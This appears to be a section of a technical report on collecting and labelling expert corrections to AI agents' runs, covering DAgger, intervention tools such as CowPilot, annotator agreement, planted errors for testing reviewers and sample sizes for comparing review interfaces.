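The correction should be something the agent could have chosen with the information it had. Here the agent had already opened the notes on weight. If nobody had written down how Hospital C keeps its records, a target stating this fact would teach the model to make claims it can't support. Counting the missing weights for each hospital would still be a good target, because the agent could do it without knowing the answer.

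These details are easier to record during the run than to reconstruct afterward. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people using agents to operate desktop programs, collected screenshots, the participants' commands and the agents' actions. The researchers suggest that future work also label rejected actions, recovery attempts and changed decisions. A "reject" button in the interface would label rejected actions automatically.

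### What each form of feedback produces

Most forms of feedback supply only part of such an entry.

| Form of feedback | What the software must log | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The text, the step it refers to and what the agent did next | A critique, plus an imitation example if the revised action was right |
| Plan edit | The request, both versions of the plan and the reason for the change | The new plan to imitate, and the two plans as a preference pair |
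| Message edit with a restart | The checkpoint, both messages and the result of each branch | A preference pair, if the new branch does better |
| Takeover | When control changed hands, the agent's rejected action and everything the person did | One imitation example per human step, and a preference pair for the first step |
| Step label | The step, the label and the parts of the trace that the expert opened | A step-level reward |
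| Choice between two continuations | The shared context, both continuations, their order on the screen and the choice | A preference pair |

A takeover gives a clean preference pair only for its first step, because later steps start from a situation that the agent's own action would not have produced. To get a cleaner comparison later in the run, the harness can run the agent twice from one checkpoint and ask the expert to choose between the two continuations. These should be short, because a choice between two 100-step continuations doesn't show which steps made the difference. The expert also needs a "neither" option, because both continuations might delete Hospital C.

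Some feedback can improve later runs without changing the model. *UI-Mate* converts a recorded demonstration into a list of subtasks, each with a goal and a test for completion, and shows the agent the relevant part during a new task. *ReSAIL* (2026) describes a way to write such guidance from mistakes. A model attempts each step of a run whose correct actions are known. A model then writes a short guideline from a log that pairs each wrong attempt with the correct action, under instructions not to turn a wrong attempt into advice. For the hospital run, the guideline might be "count missing values for each hospital before deleting rows". An expert can read the guidelines and delete a bad one, but finding and removing it is much harder once a model has learned it in training.

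### Editing a message and running it again

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built AGDebugger for teams of agents that work by messaging one another. The software saves the agents' states before each message. When a developer edits an old message, AGDebugger restores the agents to that point and continues on a new branch, keeping the old one for comparison. The restored state is approximate. For an agent that browses the web, the software saves the address and the position on the page, but not the page's full state.

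Eight people experienced with language models each spent 30 minutes trying to repair one of two failed runs. One run was a 71-message attempt to look up a baseball statistic, and the other was a 90-message attempt to compare the birthplaces of US presidents. The researchers gave participants a list of errors based on what six earlier participants had found. Those six had typically read for about ten minutes before editing anything.

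The eight people made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two people got the agents to the right answer, although participants rated the reset feature's helpfulness 4.9 out of 5 on average. Both successful edits were near the beginning of the run. Two successes are weak evidence, but an early edit may work better because it leaves fewer misguided messages in the agents' context.

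Epperson and colleagues used the edits for debugging, not training. As training data, the two branches have the advantage of being identical up to the edited message. But if both fail, as they did for most participants, the outcomes don't show that the edited message is better. Some edits were clearly unsuitable as examples, such as those that told the browsing agent to visit several websites when it could follow only one instruction at a time.

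Even when the new branch succeeds, a single rerun is weak evidence that the edit helped. In the email experiment described earlier, participants often couldn't tell whether their edits had any effect. The harness should therefore run both versions several times before storing them as a preference pair with each version's success count.

### Why corrections to the agent's own mistakes are valuable

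An expert's demonstration seldom shows how to recover from deleting 11,000 patient records, because the expert wouldn't have deleted them. But agents need to learn how to recover from mistakes. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), an agent called GUI-Owl-7B completed 28.7% of tasks when the "error depth", roughly the number of wrong steps it had to recover from, was zero, and 10.4% when it was five. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project that records people using computers, deliberately accepts recordings with mistakes, provided that the mistakes can be identified and used.

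*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much this gap in the data can matter. A model that copies an expert makes a small mistake and enters a situation that the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. If its error rate is ε per step in the expert's situations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

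Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the model's own situations:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier examples, train again on all of them, and return to step 2.

Suppose the trained model has an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the limits are as follows:

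| Where the model has an error rate of 0.001 | How well the expert can recover | Limit on the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| In the expert's situations | Not considered | T²ε = 40 |
| In its own situations | One error costs at most 1 step (u = 1) | uTε = 0.2 |
| In its own situations | One error costs up to 10 steps (u = 10) | uTε = 2 |
| In its own situations | One error can spoil the whole run (u = 200) | uTε = 40 |

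These are upper limits, not predictions. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it. For these values, the example's formula gives about 18 mistakes, which is less than half the limit of 40 but still about 90 times 0.2.

The comparison between 40 and 0.2 assumes the same error rate in both kinds of situation. A model may do worse in the confusing situations it creates for itself. If its error rate there were 0.01, the limit with u = 1 would be 2, still far below 40.

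DAgger also loses its advantage when the expert can't recover from the agent's error. The expert can restore the deleted rows at step 33 with one command, but can't recall the report once the agent has sent it to every hospital. The proof also assumes an expert who can give the right action in every situation, enough rounds of training, and a loss function with a mathematical shape that large neural networks generally don't have. The result is therefore a good reason to collect corrections from agents' own runs, but it doesn't guarantee how many errors will remain.

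### Letting the expert decide when to take over

Standard DAgger would require the expert's input on all 480 steps of the hospital run, far more than they have time for. Kelly and colleagues introduced a variant for robots in 2019, called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which a person watches and takes control only when they think it necessary. The person's actions during the takeover become the new training examples.

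Robotics teams still use the method. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the software keeps the last five seconds of the robot's movements. The operator can return the robot to any point in that window, so the correction begins before the error has grown. An on-screen display then helps the operator match the robot's pose before taking control. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) records the whole run, including both the robot's actions and the human corrections, and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.

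An interface for agents could borrow all three ideas by letting the expert go back to the faulty step, showing the current state before the handover, and logging the rejected actions. It would need to keep much more than five seconds of history, though, because an expert might not notice a deleted hospital until hours later. HG-DAgger saves the expert a lot of time, but it collects examples only from situations where the expert saw a reason to act.

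### Tests with coding agents

Two recent experiments tested corrections of this kind on agents that fix software bugs, using a stronger model in place of the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) started each bug with a weaker model and switched to a stronger one at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns looking for the bug without finding it, then the stronger one took over and fixed it. The researchers kept the runs whose final code passed the tests and trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's part.

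This raised the success rate on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by 14% for a small model and 13% for a larger one, compared with training on runs that the stronger model did alone. These are relative gains, so the differences in percentage points are much smaller. Test conditions can also shift scores by several points. For example, one earlier model scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but 40.2% in its developers' own report.

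*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, either the weaker or the stronger model was chosen at random to act, and the stronger one was chosen less often as training continued. The stronger model supplied the action it would have taken at every turn, even when the weaker model acted. On the same benchmark, this beat the best alternative training method by 3.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the gains were only one and three tasks, respectively.

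These results support training on situations the agent reaches itself, but the expert was played by a model, which can answer at every turn without getting tired. The APOLLO experiment described in the first section is closer to the hospital case because people gave the corrections, although they advised the agent and didn't take over its work.

Lauffer and colleagues also found that training a model on its own successful runs could make it much worse. Some of those runs contained long loops in which the model repeatedly read the same files, and training reinforced the habit. The researchers removed any run in which the model repeated an identical action three times in a row or issued 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. A successful run can therefore contain steps that aren't worth imitating. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* selects individual steps from both successful and failed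 runs.

### Interventions in a web browser

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that records people's corrections to an agent. The agent highlights the button or field it wants to use and gives its reason. The person has up to five seconds to object before the action runs. If the person rejects the action or pauses the agent, the extension starts recording the person's clicks, typing and scrolling. The language model GPT-4o then removes irrelevant events, rewrites the rest in the format of the agent's own actions, and adds descriptions. When the person presses "resume", the agent continues with those actions in its history.

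Three of the researchers tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks. The agent completed 48% alone, the researchers completed 89% alone, and together they completed 95%. When working with the agent, the researchers performed an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps per task. This saves effort but yields few corrections, so a team would need thousands of tasks to collect thousands of corrections.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) used CowPilot to build a larger dataset called CowCorpus. Twenty people each completed ten standard tasks and ten of their own choice, for 400 runs in total. The paper reports 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people, but its averages per task imply only about 500 human steps.

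People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck, couldn't handle a complicated page, or made a choice that didn't suit them. For example, some asked it to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised what they wanted only when they saw its choice. The agent hadn't made a mistake, and training on the correction as if it had would teach the model one person's favourite brand. It would be better to teach the model to ask. This is why the log entry for the hospital run separates mistakes from preferences.

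Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often and when they stepped in and whether they returned control.

| Group | What people did | What their logs can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves | How to finish, but not whether the agent could have continued |
| Hands-on | Stepped in often and passed control back and forth | Many corrections, mostly from later in the run |
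| Hands-off | Almost never stepped in | Little about which steps were right |
| Collaborative | Stepped in selectively and earlier, then returned control | Short corrections, followed by evidence of how the agent used them |

The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether a person would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, whose data contained no interventions. People intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

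| Model | Interventions predicted, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 16 | 59 | 68.1% |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over two untrained models that did very badly. The best trained model classified no more steps correctly than a rule that never predicts an intervention, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. It was still more useful than that rule, because half of the interventions it predicted were correct.

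The team also built a version of the agent that asks for help when a model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated CowPilot. Only four of the sixteen had also used CowPilot, and the study didn't test whether the new version helped people catch more errors. A model trained on interventions predicts when people will step in, which may not be when they should.

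### How intervention data can mislead

The log should distinguish between steps the expert explicitly approved, steps they opened without comment, and steps they never saw. Otherwise, silence is easily mistaken for approval. In CowPilot's log, an action that nobody noticed looks the same as one that somebody checked and accepted. If the hospital expert opens 48 of the 480 steps and rejects one, the other 47 count as weak approval at most. The expert has made no judgement on the 432 steps they never opened, so training should leave those without a label. Even a click on "allow" is weak evidence that a step was safe, since testers in Anthropic's experiment allowed 86% of the dangerous commands.

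Late corrections can put the blame on the wrong step. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a median "error horizon" of 17 steps in tests of agents that work across several programs. The error horizon is the number of steps between an error and the point where it becomes visible. The hospital expert intervened at step 48, 16 steps after the deletion. Software that attached the correction to step 48 would penalise a harmless action and leave the deletion at step 32 looking correct. A better interface would ask the expert where the problem began and suggest the last step that changed the affected data. It should leave the steps in between unlabelled, because many of them were reasonable responses to a table that the agent believed was complete.

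Experts also correct only the errors they notice, so errors that are hard to see are underrepresented in the data. The researchers who tested CowPilot often stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or clicked on something obviously wrong. Suppose a run contains ten visible errors like these and ten silent ones, and the expert catches nine of the visible errors and four of the silent ones. Silent errors are half of the total but only 31% of the corrections. A model trained on these corrections may improve most on visible errors, which would leave the next reviewer with a higher share of silent ones.

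A developer could compensate by weighting each correction by 1 divided by the chance of catching that kind of error. The four silent defects would then count for 4 / 0.4 = 10, and the nine visible errors for 9 / 0.9 = 10. The developer can estimate the catch rates by planting known errors. Weighting cannot compensate for a kind of error that nobody catches.

Letting participants choose what to share can also skew the data. In CowCorpus, people could attempt each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. They may have left out the runs that went worst, which would have been the most useful for learning about recovery.

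Finally, the reasoning in a training example may not be the expert's. In *UI-Mate*, a second model added the reasoning to the human recordings. AgentNet, the dataset from the OpenCUA project, includes a reflection on each step, but according to *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the process that generates the reflection compares only the screens before and after that step. It therefore can't explain a correction caused by something 16 steps earlier. For the hospital run, the generated reflection might be that the expert restored the rows "to get more data", which would teach the model the right action for the wrong reason.

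This invented text could make up much of the training data. In the examples by Lù and Reddy, where one large model wrote both the reasoning and the actions, reasoning accounted for about half of the average response. If human corrections had the same format, half of the text the agent is trained to imitate might come from a model that had no contact with the expert.

An expert correcting a run can type a reason, such as "Hospital C does not record weight", in a few seconds. The log should store that sentence separately from any explanation a model adds, and the interface can ask the expert to confirm or change the model's longer version. If the expert gives no reason, the developer can train the model on the corrected action alone.

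## How can the labels and the interface be tested?

An expert can be wrong about which step caused a failure, and a model trained on that label would learn the error. One way to check is to have a second expert label the same run without seeing the first expert's labels. The percentage of steps on which they agree is misleading, though, because most steps are sound and easy to agree on.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement expected if each person had given out the same number of marks at random:

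κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

As with Fleiss' kappa in Turan's study, 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark 40 of 1,000 steps as wrong.

| | Second annotator: wrong | Second annotator: sound |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: wrong | 15 | 25 |
| First annotator: sound | 25 | 935 |

Two labelers who each mark 40 of 1,000 steps as wrong might agree on 950 steps, or 95%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.3%, so kappa is only about 0.35. If each had marked half of the steps as wrong, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

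The low figure reflects a real problem, because each annotator marks 40 steps and the other disputes 25 of them. A developer who trained on one annotator's labels would penalise 25 actions that the other considers sound.

### Two people checking the same draft

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement. They studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, with seven models and three harnesses on the same 89 tasks. The runs contained more than 63,000 steps in total, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Annotators marked three points in each failed run.

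| Point in a failed run | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the eventual failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never recovered | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that revealed the error | About 16 |

In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23. In 31% of the failed runs, the decisive error was a similar unverified assumption about the task or its environment, as at step 32 of the hospital run.

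The team also used the labels to test a monitor, a separate model that read each run only up to a certain step. It recognised 18% of the runs that had passed lock-in when it was given only the task's name, and 29% when it was also given the requirements. It rarely raised an alarm before lock-in.

Labelling so many runs from scratch would have been too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence. Two of the four human annotators then checked each failed run and chose the final labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 and was 0.83 for the cause of the decisive error.

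Because both people began with the same draft, these figures may overstate how well they would agree on their own. Suppose two people working from scratch would reach a kappa of 0.35, and each would agree with the draft to the same degree. If each now accepts the draft without thinking 80% of the time, both do so on 64% of the labels and agree automatically. Kappa becomes

0.64 + 0.36 × 0.35 = 0.77,

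although neither has become a better judge. The real annotators read the complete runs and verified the evidence, so they were probably more careful than this. A sample labelled without the draft would show how much it mattered.

For the three points in time, Zhao and colleagues report weighted kappas of at least 0.94. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which suits a study of timing. But a correction used for training has to be attached to the exact step, and a high weighted kappa is weak evidence that annotators agree on that step. For example, suppose the chosen step varies across runs with a standard deviation of 12, and two annotators always choose steps three apart, each choosing the earlier step half the time. If the weights are squared distances, their kappa would be 0.97 even though they never choose the same step.

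People can also agree well without a draft if the question is broad and the definitions are clear. Three experts who independently labelled 15 runs using MAST, a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, reached a kappa of 0.88. But MAST labels describe a whole run and don't locate the faulty step. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 on whether agents had properly established the facts they shared.

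### Locating the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts to find the faulty step in 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The resulting dataset, Who&When, defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that the later steps adapt correctly. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, an error at step t is decisive when

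Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one gets the label. The experts had to imagine the corrected run and sometimes visit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked information or the page didn't contain it.

The experts spent 84 hours on this work, or about 27 minutes per run, even though the runs were short. Runs from the dataset's one hand-built system had a median of about 33 steps, and the others had a median of about 10. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion.

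Labelling only the earliest error also leaves out useful information. If only step 32 of the hospital run were labelled, the next model would learn nothing about the misuse of the 2025 data at step 260. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in 34 of 95 runs.

That team had a model label 88 of the Who&When runs without using the human labels. The model chose the same step as the experts in 40 runs and came within one step in 52. When they differed, the model usually chose an earlier step, partly because it was labeling the first error that led to the failure rather than the decisive one. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it shows how much a model's labels can differ from people's when the two work independently.

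The human labels also concealed a technical fault. In 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-built system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had given. In 21 of those 25, the labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but training on the label alone would treat a software crash as bad judgement. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes the simple precaution of removing runs that failed for such technical reasons before anyone labels them.

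For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators tried to label every error in a run, not just the decisive one. They found 841 errors in 148 runs. Labelling a run took 30 to 40 minutes, or about two hours including four rounds of checking.

The team describes agreement as high because reviewers changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of the operations they checked. This figure has the same weakness as a shared draft because the reviewers could see the existing labels. It also includes operations that contained no error. The reviewers changed about 62 of the 1,141 operations they checked, but at the dataset's overall rate, only about 330 of the 1,141 would have contained errors.

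Some labeling problems remained after four rounds. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that TRAIL's annotators sometimes placed an error on the model's decision and sometimes on the tool call that followed, even when the errors were related. Some of their written reasons contradicted the text they had marked.

### When both experts have a point

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed run often has no single correct label. In the study, three experts independently judged every step of 289 runs, giving a reason and a better action for each step they marked. The experts differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expected the agent to search the web first, while another thought it could reasonably start by writing code.

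The researchers keep all of the judgements and rank steps by the share of experts who marked them. A developer could use the same share as a training weight, so that a step marked by two of three experts gets a weight of two thirds. This works well when the experts disagree about strategy, but badly when only one of the three knows about Hospital C, because the correct label then gets the lowest weight.

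Experts can also disagree because the interface shows them different information. In the hospital run, an expert who sees only the trace would blame step 260, while one who can open the agent's input would blame the summary at step 190. Comparing their written reasons would reveal that they saw different information, and showing both experts the same input would probably resolve the disagreement.

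A team should save the original labels and reasons before annotators discuss them. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators discussed uncertain cases until everyone agreed. The discussion may have improved the final labels, but those labels no longer show which cases were difficult.

### Letting a model label first

Several tools try to make this work faster. Annotrace, which Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, built for labelling agents' steps, reads six common log formats and turns each run into a nested list. If one agent delegates a question to another, the second agent's searches appear beneath that request. The process has four parts:

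1. The user writes a goal, such as finding the step that caused a wrong answer.
2. A model reads ten sample runs and proposes up to three questions with up to four possible answers each, which the user can edit.
3. The model answers the questions for a run, and the person accepts or changes its answers.
4. The software records who gave each answer and reports both the percentage of agreement and kappa for any two annotators, human or AI.

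Labelling individual steps can reveal problems in successful runs too. In one example, the agents gave the right answer after eight wasted search cycles.

There is little evidence that the AI's labels are accurate. Two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers (kappa 0.82). With so few answers, the true agreement could plausibly be from 72% to 97%, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues don't test whether people label more accurately with the software.

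Starting from a draft saves time. In TRAIL, one round of checking took 20 minutes, compared with 30 to 40 for labelling from scratch, although people wrote those drafts. The risk is anchoring, where reviewers stay close to an answer they have already seen, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

Even so, a draft can improve the final labels. In an invented example, a person and a model each find 60% of the faulty steps when working alone. If the person sees the model's draft first and finds only 30% of the faulty steps it missed, the final labels contain 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 72% of the faulty steps. If the person labels first and then sees the model's answers, the final labels could contain 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%, provided that the two tend to miss different errors and the person accepts the model's correct additions.

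Labelling before seeing the model's draft takes longer, but it keeps the expert's attention on errors the model misses. When experts start from a draft, those errors remain in the labels, and a new model trained on those labels may miss them too. A reasonable compromise is to use drafts for most runs and have experts label a random tenth without them. Annotrace records who gave each answer, which would make the two groups easier to compare.

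### Planting known errors

Agreement between annotators can't reveal an error that they both miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research showing that when one person misses a rare target in an image, a second person tends to miss it too. To learn how many errors reviewers miss, a team must already know where some of the errors are.

For years, airports have tested security officers with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images they check. The officers learn afterwards whether they found them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a detection rate of 88% at one airport. At many airports, an officer whose rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test.

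Those rates mean little if the planted items look fake. In the same study, 51 officers rated 600 of these images and judged 34% to be unrealistic. For example, an item might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. If officers caught every unrealistic item, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. Officers might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

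A planted error in an agent's run can also be easy to spot because it doesn't match the rest of the run. If a developer changes only the text of step 32, the trace will show that 11,000 rows are gone while later outputs still show 40,000. It is better to restore a checkpoint in a copy of the environment, replace one action and let the agent continue. Using a copy keeps the error from affecting anyone's real work. Errors that agents made in earlier runs are even more realistic.

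Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by counteracting the low-prevalence effect. Chen and Howe tested whether extra targets would help. In one condition, two volunteers searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one volunteer searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

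With the extra images, volunteers found more of the real targets but also gave more false alarms. In the first of two experiments, they searched for 23 seconds before deciding an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without the extra images. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in sensitivity. Planting errors seems mainly to make people more willing to report something, which is useful when misses do more harm than false alarms. Two studies with professionals, one on cell samples and one on baggage, found that short blocks with many targets did improve sensitivity.

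A team would have to add about 340 faulty steps to the existing 480 to reach 44% in the hospital run. A few planted errors are therefore more useful for measuring reviewers than for keeping them alert. But they measure individuals poorly. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide a range to justify sending someone for retraining.

Reviewers may also resent being tested in secret. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the extra targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. A team can tell reviewers that it plants errors without saying where. It can then reveal each error as soon as the reviewer has finished with the run, because an expert could otherwise spend hours trying to fix it.

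Planted errors must stay out of the training data. If a reviewer overlooks a planted deletion and the software counts unmarked steps as correct, the next model is trained to delete patient records. Even a correctly labeled planted step can mislead, because the data shows the agent choosing an action that it might never choose. The harness should give planted steps a tag hidden from reviewers, then leave those steps and everything that follows from them out of the exported data.

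### Comparing two interfaces

A team can compare two displays by randomly assigning reviewers to one or the other and having them check work that contains known errors. The team needs more than one measure, because an interface can save time by encouraging reviewers to accept everything.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of known errors that reviewers find and correct | The main test of effective oversight |
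| False alarms | Share of sound steps that reviewers mark as wrong | Flagging everything would catch every error |
| Time | Minutes per run, including finding one's place | Expert hours are the main cost |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with the share of correct judgements | Unwarranted confidence hides missed errors |
| Workload | NASA-TLX scores | People may abandon a tiring interface |
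| Decline over a session | Errors caught early and late, with cases in random order | A short trial can hide fatigue |
| Training value | Improvement of the trained agent per expert hour | More labels may not mean better labels |

Reviewers should state their confidence as a percentage, so that the team can compare it directly with how often they are right. The Brier score is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

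where the outcome is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time scores 0.23 by always stating 65% and 0.29 by always stating 90%. The score also depends on accuracy, so the team should look separately at confidence in missed errors, which rose with the linked requirements in the Microsoft study.

To measure training value, the team gives each interface the same number of expert hours, trains copies of the same model on the resulting feedback, and tests both on new tasks. It then calculates

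(score after training − score before training) / expert hours.

If 100 hours with one interface produce 3,000 labels and raise the score from 40% to 43%, while 100 hours with another produce 1,000 labels and raise it to 45%, the second interface is better, even though it produces labels more slowly. APOLLO's experiment compared training with and without human advice, but it didn't compare interfaces. Comparing them requires several training runs per interface, because scores can vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the labels. The new tasks should include silent defects so that the test measures the improvement that matters most.

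### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 65% of errors with the current interface and the team hopes that a new one will raise this to 80%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of errors that reviewers must judge with each interface is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

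where p₁ = 0.65, p₂ = 0.80 and p̄ is their average, 0.725. The result is 138 independent judgements per interface. The third Microsoft study had 24 wrong answers per interface. Starting from 65%, a test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the new interface raised the rate to about 96%.

Judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on all of them. If each person judges m errors, the team should multiply the sample by

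1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. The table assumes a modest correlation of 0.1.

| Errors judged by each person | Judgements needed per interface | People needed per interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 |
| 4 | 180 | 45 |
| 10 | 263 | 27 |
| 20 | 401 | 21 |

Going from 10 errors per person to 20 reduces the number of people needed by only six. Having each person use both interfaces can reduce that number further, because differences in skill between people cancel out. Half of the people should then start with each interface, since practice could otherwise make the second one look better.

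The errors in a test need to vary, because some are far harder to catch than others, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A test that used the same two defects 138 times would show which interface works best for those two defects, but little about others.

Measuring false alarms takes a larger sample because they are rarer. Detecting an increase in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% takes about 435 independent judgements of sound steps per interface. A long run easily supplies that many steps, but they are related, so judgements of them are not fully independent.

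The expert time needed depends on how common the errors are. If half of the cases contain an error and each case takes 20 minutes, 138 errors per interface require 552 cases and 184 expert hours in total. If only one case in ten contains an error, which is closer to ordinary work, the total is 920 hours. Planting one error in some long runs and none in others takes less expert time, and reviewers still have to search through hundreds of sound steps to find the error.
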